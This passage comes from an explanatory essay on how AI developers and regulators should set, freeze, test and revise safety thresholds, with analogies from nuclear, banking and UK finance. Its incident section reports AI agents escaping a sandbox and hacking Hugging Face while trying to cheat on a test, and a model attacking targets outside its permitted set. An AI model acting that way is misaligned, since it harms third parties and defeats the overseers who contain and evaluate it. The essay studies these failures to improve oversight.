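A tester looks for the attack most likely to prove the developer wrong. If the developer claims that no group with the criminals' budget can get the model's help, one success refutes the claim. A claim that s is at most 10% can survive a success, though the developer then needs more attempts to support it. In both cases the attack has to fall within the threat model, so an intelligence agency's success doesn't refute a claim about criminals with modest skills. The organisers should settle the attackers' budget and tools before the test, because the developer will be tempted to call any successful attack unrealistic.

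Attacks that are all far above the threshold do little to locate it. Suppose the developer wants to know which score on a hacking benchmark corresponds to a 25% success rate at reaching the records. It gives four models to four groups of 100 recruits, with these invented results:

| Model's benchmark score | Recruits who reach the records |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 40 | 14% |
| 60 | 28% |
| 80 | 45% |

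A straight line between the two middle results reaches 25% at a score of about 56. If the developer had tested only the two strongest models, it would have learned that the threshold was probably below 60, but not how far below. The estimate is still rough, because 28 successes among 100 recruits are compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 38%. The developer should assign its next round of recruits to models that score between 40 and 70, where another result could move the threshold, rather than use them to make the strongest model's figure more precise.

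Setting thresholds needs a wider range of people than testing safeguards does, because the thresholds bind people who will never see the exercise. A hospital manager knows which departments can't close, and a patient may object to a harm that the developer counted as minor. A rival company can point out that it has no way to measure the proposed limit. In a test, most of these people would add little, and each extra person who sees the scenarios makes a leak more likely.

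A wrong test result usually affects one safeguard until the next test, while a wrong threshold affects every test that uses it. Suppose the developer sets the limit on uplift at six percentage points when it should be three. A model at the limit, with safeguards that let through 10% of attempts, adds $6 million of harm a year, twice the tolerance, and passes every test. More careful testing won't reveal the mistake, because the testers are correctly applying the wrong number. A limit that is too low holds back useful models that would have stayed within the tolerance. People usually notice that error sooner, because the companies that lose money complain.

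### When the same scenarios set and test a threshold

Suppose the developer has not yet decided how much uplift to permit. It runs 30 attempts on the safeguard, all of which fail, and uses the result to calculate the permitted uplift, u = T / (N × s × H). If it takes the 30 failures to mean that s is zero, the formula sets no limit on uplift, so the developer could release a model that made every attack it assisted succeed. If it instead uses the 9.5% upper bound for s, the permitted uplift is 3 / (200 × 0.095 × 5), or about 3.2 percentage points.

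Using the upper bound corrects the arithmetic, but the developer can still go wrong by citing the same 30 attempts as proof that its new limit is safe. With s at 9.5% and uplift at 3.2 points, the added harm is $3 million a year, exactly the tolerance. The added harm would have been the same whatever the red team found. For example, if ten of the 30 attempts had succeeded, the upper bound on s would have been about 50% and the permitted uplift 0.6 points, which also gives $3 million. The calculation is a reasonable way to derive a limit, but it doesn't test the limit, because no result could have made the developer fail.

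The same problem can arise when a developer uses scenarios to choose between safeguards. Suppose it tries ten versions of a filter on the same 30 scenarios and keeps the one that lets the fewest attacks through. If every version really lets through 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, there is an 87% chance that the winner lets through at most one of the 30. Its failure rate would then appear to be about 3% or less, but because it won by chance, it would let through three attacks on average in 30 new scenarios.

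*Adding Shots on Target* (Bartels, 2017) describes a game that served two purposes. A RAND team had designed a mathematical model of how a conflict in space might escalate, and ran a short game with experts before paying for the full program. The team expected players to become more aggressive when they felt at a disadvantage, and they did. That was a fair test, because the team made the prediction before the game. The players also took actions purely to signal their intentions, which the model had left out, so the team decided to add signalling. The game was a good reason to make that change, but it couldn't also test the revised model, which would require new players.

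### Exploring first, then testing

The developer can avoid circularity by exploring first and testing later on different material. RAND's games about defending the Baltic states followed roughly this order. In the early games, players repeatedly found that the Baltic capitals were so close to the Russian border that forces had to be in place before a war began. Analysts then studied particular military capabilities in more detail, with methods better suited to technical questions. Bartels warns that treating exploratory work as confirmation can end the search before anyone understands the problem.

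When the exploration ends, the developer writes down the threshold and stops changing it. The document should include the pass mark, the number of attempts, the version of the threat model and who will decide the outcome. If some of this could help an attacker, the developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the document, which is a short code calculated from its text. Anyone who sees the document later can repeat the calculation, and the codes won't match if the developer has changed a word.

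The test then uses scenarios that nobody consulted when setting the threshold or building the safeguard. Suppose the writers produce 60 hospital scenarios. Someone outside the safeguard team picks 30 at random and seals them, while the developer explores with the rest. The choice has to be random because a person choosing by hand might reserve the easy ones for the test. The sealed scenarios can be used for only one test, so if the safeguard fails and the developer uses the failures to repair it, the next test needs new scenarios.

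Random selection doesn't remove the writers' blind spots, which affect both halves of the list. In the Carnegie Mellon war game, holding back half of the blue team's list would not have revealed the attacks the team had missed. Some of the sealed scenarios should therefore come from people who didn't help write the originals.

Organisers of tabletop exercises can't expect officials to play 30 scenarios, but they can hold back one crisis for testing. The health ministry could develop its emergency plan using attacks on hospital records, then test it with an attack on ambulance dispatch. The test would show whether the plan works only for the kind of crisis that officials had practised.

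Separate groups should also set the threshold, build the safeguard and run the test, because each has reasons to favour a particular result. Bartels points out that many war-game designers are contractors who want to please their clients, while others work in offices that expect support for the official view. She recommends documenting the designers' reasoning so that others can check it. Separating the roles goes further but costs money, and a company with 20 employees can't staff three teams. Such a company can at least ask an outsider to keep the sealed scenarios and judge the results.

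If the people setting the threshold never talk to the testers, they may choose one that nobody can measure, such as a rise from 10% to 11.5% in the share of recruits who reach the records. The teams should share information freely while they are exploring and stop sharing it when they freeze the threshold.

The developer also needs a published rule for changing the threshold. The rule should state which events can prompt a review and who approves a new threshold, and it should apply the new threshold only to later tests. After a change, the developer can score its most recent test under both the old and new thresholds, so outsiders can see whether the change turned a fail into a pass. War-gamers often cite Millennium Challenge, a US military game, as a warning. According to War on the Rocks, changing a game's rules without a clear justification makes players lose faith in the designers and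 invalidates the results.

### Mock attacks on US nuclear plants

In US nuclear security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fixes the threat model, called the design basis threat, and plants are tested against it. It describes the attackers that a plant's defences must be able to deal with. The NRC explains in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) that its security rules protect against two design basis threats, one for radiological sabotage and one for theft or diversion of nuclear material. A rule for some reactors in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers threats "up to and including" the design basis threat. A plant can meet such a standard without showing that it could defeat a stronger force.

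Mock attackers then try to defeat the plant's security force. The NRC has run these force-on-force exercises since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), and matches them to the design basis threat. Because the regulator decides beforehand how strong the attackers should be, the plant's owner can't pass by choosing a weak opponent, and can't easily argue after a loss that the attackers were unrealistically strong.

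The fixed standard can become outdated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* reports that the requirements had fallen behind the real terrorist threat by the time of the 2001 attacks. The NRC later increased the size of the attacking force that plants had to plan for. Each operating reactor also has only one round of exercises every three years. Repelling a single attack would be compatible with a plant losing up to 95% of such attacks.

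In April 2026, the commissioners weakened the separation between the plants and their examiner. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Requirements* (2026), staff will present the outcomes as being about "learning and correcting any weaknesses". Plants will have a larger role in developing the scenarios, though the Commission keeps its authority to review and approve them. After the current three-year inspection cycle, the Commission will stop running its own mock attacks and will instead observe one exercise that each plant runs itself.

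The emphasis on learning could help, because a plant that is less afraid of a bad mark may try harder scenarios and be more open about its weaknesses. But if no outcome counts as a failure, the exercise is no longer a test. A plant that helps write the scenario and later runs the mock attack also has a reason to make the exercise easy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects to the loss of independent inspections, which Congress required after the 2001 attacks.

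The commissioners told staff to adjust their oversight promptly if plants' performance declines significantly. A decline may be hard to detect, because better results could come from stronger defences or from weaker mock attackers. During the transition, inspectors will see exercises with and without plant-supplied attackers, so they could check whether plants do better against their own.

In June 2026, the NRC also proposed replacing many detailed security requirements with performance-based criteria. It estimates that the whole package would save industry and the regulator $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that owners could dramatically weaken their defences. The mock attacks matter more if plants have more freedom to choose their defences,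 because inspectors can rely less on a checklist.

An AI regulator could borrow the idea of naming the attacker that every developer must withstand. But new AI models can make attackers more capable, which nuclear plants don't, so the regulator would have to review the threat whenever models improved, not only after an event like the 2001 attacks. Attacks on AI systems also spread more easily. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can copy it, whereas someone who gets past the guards at one nuclear plant still has to attack the next one.

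### US bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses scenario results to set part of the capital that large banks must hold as a cushion against losses. This part is called the stress capital buffer. Each year the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession and estimates how much money the banks would lose in it. *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (regreport.info, 2026) describes the 2026 scenario, in which unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%.

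This arrangement bases the requirement directly on the risk. A bank that makes riskier loans loses more in the scenario, so it has to hold more capital. The Fed doesn't need a second exercise to translate the result into a limit.

But the stress test is vulnerable to the circularity problem. A bank that holds enough capital to cover its losses in one imagined recession will pass the same test again if its business doesn't change. Passing is weak evidence that the buffer would be large enough in a different recession. The requirement can also jump from year to year because the Fed has changed its scenario or calculations, even if the bank is no riskier.

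On 30 September 2026, the Fed's board voted 6–1 for reforms that address some of these problems (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years, so results that called for buffers of 3% and 5% would average to 4%. The averaging begins in 2028, and the Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in the requirements by about half without materially changing the total (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). Banks with large trading businesses will also face two market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. This makes it harder for a bank to prepare for one particular shock.

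The Fed had already shown some concern for reviewing its models before letting their results change the requirements. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took public comments into account.

Public comment may expose errors in the Fed's models, but it also gives banks a say in the scenarios that set their own requirements. Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the stress test and leave the Fed relying on one that lacked credibility. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, objects to using the test to set capital requirements at all, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese-language news article by 鲍. He thinks the Fed should instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions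 and make them correct problems.

Appel's proposal would end the circularity, but it would also give supervisors more discretion and make it harder for banks to predict what they had to do. Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024 to get more transparency. A published method limits the regulator's discretion as well as the bank's, which is a benefit even if the method is imperfect.

The main difference between banking and AI is that bank capital can absorb a loss whatever caused it. A buffer calculated for a collapse in house prices also helps in a recession with another cause. AI safeguards are usually more specific, and a filter that blocks help with hospital attacks may do nothing about biological weapons. A requirement based on one scenario would therefore leave many more risks uncovered in AI than in banking. An AI developer also has to keep its detailed attack scenarios from criminals,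 who could use them to exploit weak points. The Fed can publish its recession scenario without this risk.

### Impact tolerances in UK finance

British financial regulators require firms to set a tolerance before testing whether they can stay within it. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience*, which took effect in March 2022, banks and insurers must identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each. An impact tolerance is the maximum disruption to a service before any more would threaten the firm's soundness or, depending on the firm, policyholders or the country's financial stability. It always includes a length of time.

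To find that point, a firm can imagine that a service is unavailable for a day, judge the effects, and repeat the exercise with longer periods. If five days would endanger financial stability, the tolerance has to be within five days. The Authority tells firms to assume the disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability, so they can agree on a limit without first agreeing on how likely a cyberattack is.

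The firm then tests whether it can restore the service in time under "severe but plausible" scenarios. It also runs scenarios in which it expects to exceed the tolerance, to find out what would prevent it from restoring the service in time. Managers have to judge whether a breach in one of these scenarios is acceptable and be able to explain their reasoning to supervisors. The Authority accepts that some firms could not cope if, for example, the power or telephone network failed.

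One series of exercises can serve both uses without becoming circular. Suppose the health ministry decides, after consulting doctors, that no region should go without emergency care for more than 12 hours. It then tests its plan with one locked hospital, then two, then three. The region restores care within 12 hours in the first two cases but takes 20 hours in the third. The ministry can also use these results to set a response trigger, which is to bring in outside help before a third hospital is locked. The same results can serve both purposes because the ministry set the 12-hour tolerance after consulting doctors, rather than from the exercise results. If it responded to the third case by raising the tolerance to 20 hours, the exercise would become circular.

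UK firms face a similar temptation, since the same board approves the tolerances and reviews the test results. Supervisors provide an outside check, but "plausible" is open to interpretation, and a firm may be inclined to call an inconvenient scenario implausible. The tolerance also applies to each disruption separately, regardless of how often disruptions occur. Under a 12-hour limit, an emergency department could close for 11 hours every week without breaching it.

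The right limit also depends on whose harm it is meant to prevent. The Authority gives the example of a firm that holds securities for its customers. Six hours of disruption would harm the customers, which concerns the Financial Conduct Authority, while eight hours would threaten the firm, which concerns the Prudential Regulation Authority. The firm can focus on the six-hour limit, provided it can show that meeting it also satisfies the longer one. An AI company that considered only its own survival would probably set a very loose limit for attacks on hospitals, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Someone outside the company would have to set or approve the limit.

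Impact tolerances suit harms that stop growing when a service returns. They are of little use for a biological attack, because no recovery time would make the outcome acceptable. The UK tests also deliberately concentrate on response and recovery, whereas most AI safeguards are meant to prevent harm. Impact tolerances fit an AI developer's incident plans better. The hospital developer could set a limit on how long a shared jailbreak may stay open, without estimating how often one will appear. It could then plant a jailbreak in a copy of its system to see whether its staff find and close it within that limit.

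## Deciding what to change after a failed test or an incident

After a failed test or a real attack, a developer has to find out what was wrong before it changes anything. The safeguard may be weak, the threshold may be set at the wrong level, or the threat model may have left something out. Fixing one of these faults may do almost nothing about another.

### Finding the assumption that broke

Suppose the hospital safeguard passed its test, and the developer expects 10% of the year's 200 attempts to get the model's help. The 20 attempts with help succeed 5% of the time and the 180 without it succeed 2% of the time, so the developer expects an average of 4.6 successful attacks a year. One locked hospital is therefore not a sign of a fault, but ten would be, because criminals lock ten or more hospitals in only about 2% of years if the assumptions are right.

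The number of attacks doesn't show which assumption is false. Ten is what the developer should expect in each of these cases:

| What investigators find | What was wrong | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 attempts got the model's help | The safeguard, and the test that it passed | Repair the safeguard and find out why the testers missed the weakness |
| There were 435 attempts, and 10% got help | The number of attempts in the threat model | Revise the threat model and recalculate the requirement |
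| There were 200 attempts and 10% got help, but 32% of those succeeded | The capability threshold, or the trial that placed the model below it | Correct the trial or lower the threshold |

In the second case, a better filter is the wrong fix. Halving the share of attempts that get help would prevent fewer than one of the ten attacks, because most of the successful groups never used the model. Investigators should check every assumption in the written threat model against account logs, police reports and hospital records, even after they find a false one, because there may be others.

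They also need to check whether the attack fell within the stated threat model. If criminals of modest skill got through far more often than the requirement allows, the safeguard failed. If the attackers worked for an intelligence agency, the test result still holds for criminals, but the developer has to add intelligence agencies to the threat model or write down why it won't.

Sometimes every estimate turns out to be right and people still find the harm unacceptable. The responsible body can then lower the tolerance without claiming that any estimate was wrong.

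### Approving the change and testing again

The record of a change should contain the old and new wording, the assumption that proved wrong, the evidence, the people who approved the change and any model whose release depended on the change. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This process makes clear who is responsible, but all of these people belong to the company that wants to release the model.

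The law may require a developer to report an incident before it has finished investigating. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines. California allows 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's Code of Practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer should therefore label its first explanation as provisional, so that it can correct it later without seeming to change its story.

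After a repair, the developer can replay the original attack to check that it no longer works, but the next full test needs new held-back scenarios.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards to find the limit of their abilities, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. The agents escaped the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test.

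According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI's most obvious false assumption was that the sandbox would contain the agents. It had also expected agents in separate tests to work alone, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI had considered other uses of its models riskier, so the monitors that read models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

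Staff had several chances to find these faults earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the cybersecurity tests and decided they didn't need to stop the tests. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, staff blocked the weaknesses they had found and removed the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

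The staff had diagnosed a weak safeguard and repaired it. But the threat model was also wrong, because it did not include agents that would keep looking for new ways out and tell each other about them. The leaders who handled the July response had not understood the significance of the messages. A diagnosis can fail because another team has the evidence, so before approving a restart, investigators should ask who else has seen something similar.

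OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a usable response trigger because it specifies who acts, how long they have and what to do if they are unsure. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

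The company also replayed the July activity with the new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that security staff would have received an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay confirms that the repair works for this incident, but it is weak evidence of how the monitoring would perform in others, particularly since OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors.

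An unplanned event in September was a better test, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Isolation had failed again, but this time monitoring worked. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment.

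OpenAI built another test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and added decoy systems that the models could attack. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests and that GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures apply only to the conditions of that test. Help Net Security reported that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its permitted set in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations.

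METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, also investigated the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That excluded the response on 5 July and most of the warning signs described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). So outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the weeks in which it misdiagnosed the problem.

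Anthropic found a similar gap in its own threat model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes conversations on platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, had not counted these platforms as a possible source of risk. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have led to real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and warned that other gaps it didn't know about were more likely to exist.

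In both failures, the companies had left their safeguards off in places they considered safe, so better filters would not have prevented either one. The remedy is to list everywhere a model runs, including tests and contractors' tools, and check which safeguards are switched on in each place. The hospital developer's estimate of s, for example, covers only the public version of its model.

### How Astra reached the critical level

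Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level.

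Because of that doubt, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Similarly, the hospital developer's uplift trial counted a model as below the threshold only if the evidence ruled out a larger effect.

On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at the critical level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known vulnerabilities, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

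These published examples cover few kinds of software, but the first criterion refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI could have used that word to argue that Astra had not reached the threshold, but it didn't. This is evidence that developers don't always interpret their thresholds in their own favour.

A critical rating also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. When it released Astra, it limited access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also added monitors that stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its authority.

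Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient. The capability threshold had prompted action as intended, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement what refusal rate would have been too low.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to follow the recommendations only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. It also dropped its commitment to pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

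Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a prediction about competitors, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not happened yet. Anthropic had stopped believing that keeping the commitment alone would necessarily make the world safer. No test had failed, and it didn't claim to have overestimated the harm.

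GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, but it stresses that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection. Anthropic loosened only what it would have to do in future. It also promised to produce regular Risk Reports, keep a public list of non-binding safety goals, and match competitors' protections if those work better and cost about the same.

The timing is harder to defend. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The nearest equivalent threshold in Version 3.0, released two weeks later, covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model could plausibly automate entry-level research long before it reached that threshold.

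Anthropic can reply that crossing the old threshold would mainly have required a written case about the dangers of misaligned models, which it had already promised for its more capable models. Version 3.0 also has a separate threshold for AI that could carry out sabotage, which requires a similar case.

The new threshold originally referred to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and readers asked whether doubling researchers' productivity would be enough. In April, Anthropic specified that AI progress itself would have to double. It called this a clarification, but doubling progress is probably harder than doubling productivity, because progress also depends on computing power. In May, it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026)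 was in force, the fourth revision in under five months.

### Learning or loosening

Critics say companies tend to set strict thresholds when their models are far from reaching them, then relax the thresholds as the models get close. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a list of complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who objected that version 3.0 abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Those sacrifices are evidence of good intentions, but they don't explain why Anthropic had to abandon the commitments.

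*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) objects more broadly that companies and AI safety organisations use a supposed arms race to justify accepting more risk, particularly in military systems. It draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and leave the decision about accepting it to others. On this view, even a well-informed company has no right to decide by itself to accept more risk. Anthropic partly agrees, since it thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

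Developers reply that they wrote the early thresholds before they understood the threats or how to measure them. Anthropic's record supports this. Its first policy required a safety buffer large enough for a sixfold increase in scale, but in a review a year later the company admitted that its methods couldn't reliably predict one. It also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The reason Anthropic gave doesn't settle whether it was loosening its policy or applying what it had learned.

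A change in the hospital threshold shows what evidence would help. Suppose the threshold is a 25% success rate at reaching the patient records, and a new model scores 27%. With safeguards that let 10% of attempts through, the model would add $3.4 million of harm a year, which is above the $3 million tolerance. The developer then raises the threshold to 30%.

One possible reason is that better backups at hospitals have cut the harm from each successful attack from $5 million to $3 million. The tolerance would then allow a success rate of up to 35%, so the new limit is justified. Outsiders can check this claim by surveying hospitals, and it would justify the change even if the new model had scored only 15%. Another possible reason is that a rival already sells a model that scores 27%. Even if that is true, the developer has changed its baseline instead of correcting an error, and its model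 would still exceed the old tolerance. Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 is closer to this second kind.

A change made well before any model reaches the threshold can't be an attempt to let a particular model through. A late change can also be honest, since developers often learn most about a threat when a model comes close to posing it. On 18 August, 11 days after its warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework, but it was tightening its controls at the time and later judged Astra by the existing definition. Suspicion would be more reasonable if a company changed a threshold and then released a model that the old one would have blocked.

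The direction of the changes is weaker evidence than it seems. If a company made its first thresholds cautious because it knew so little, honest learning would mostly loosen them. A record of the reasons for each change is more useful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on how the company's thresholds had changed since February. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi observes that the definitions had become more detailed. More detail makes a threshold easier to check, but it can exclude cases that the simpler wording covered, so readers need both versions.

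Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the old wording of completed goals. One goal, set in February, was for the company's own methods of finding jailbreaks to match or outperform the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October. Readers can check that the company had not made the goal easier in the meantime, but they still have to trust its judgement that it met the goal.

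Outside reviewers can test that judgement. METR reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely. METR (2026) also published its review of the original text and an explanation of the differences, so readers can see what Anthropic planned to correct. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. A reviewer who saw a proposed threshold change before it took effect could do more, because the company could still drop the change.

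The dispute may soon involve limits for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to be able to adjust its proposed shared capability limits as confidence in safety techniques grows. The proposal leaves open enforcement and the role of governments. OpenAI calculated its published scores on the proposed measure with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If developers decide for themselves when confidence has grown enough, critics will make the same accusation about the shared limits. A government could reduce that risk by requiring an outside body to approve each increase and by fixing in advance what evidence a developer must provide.
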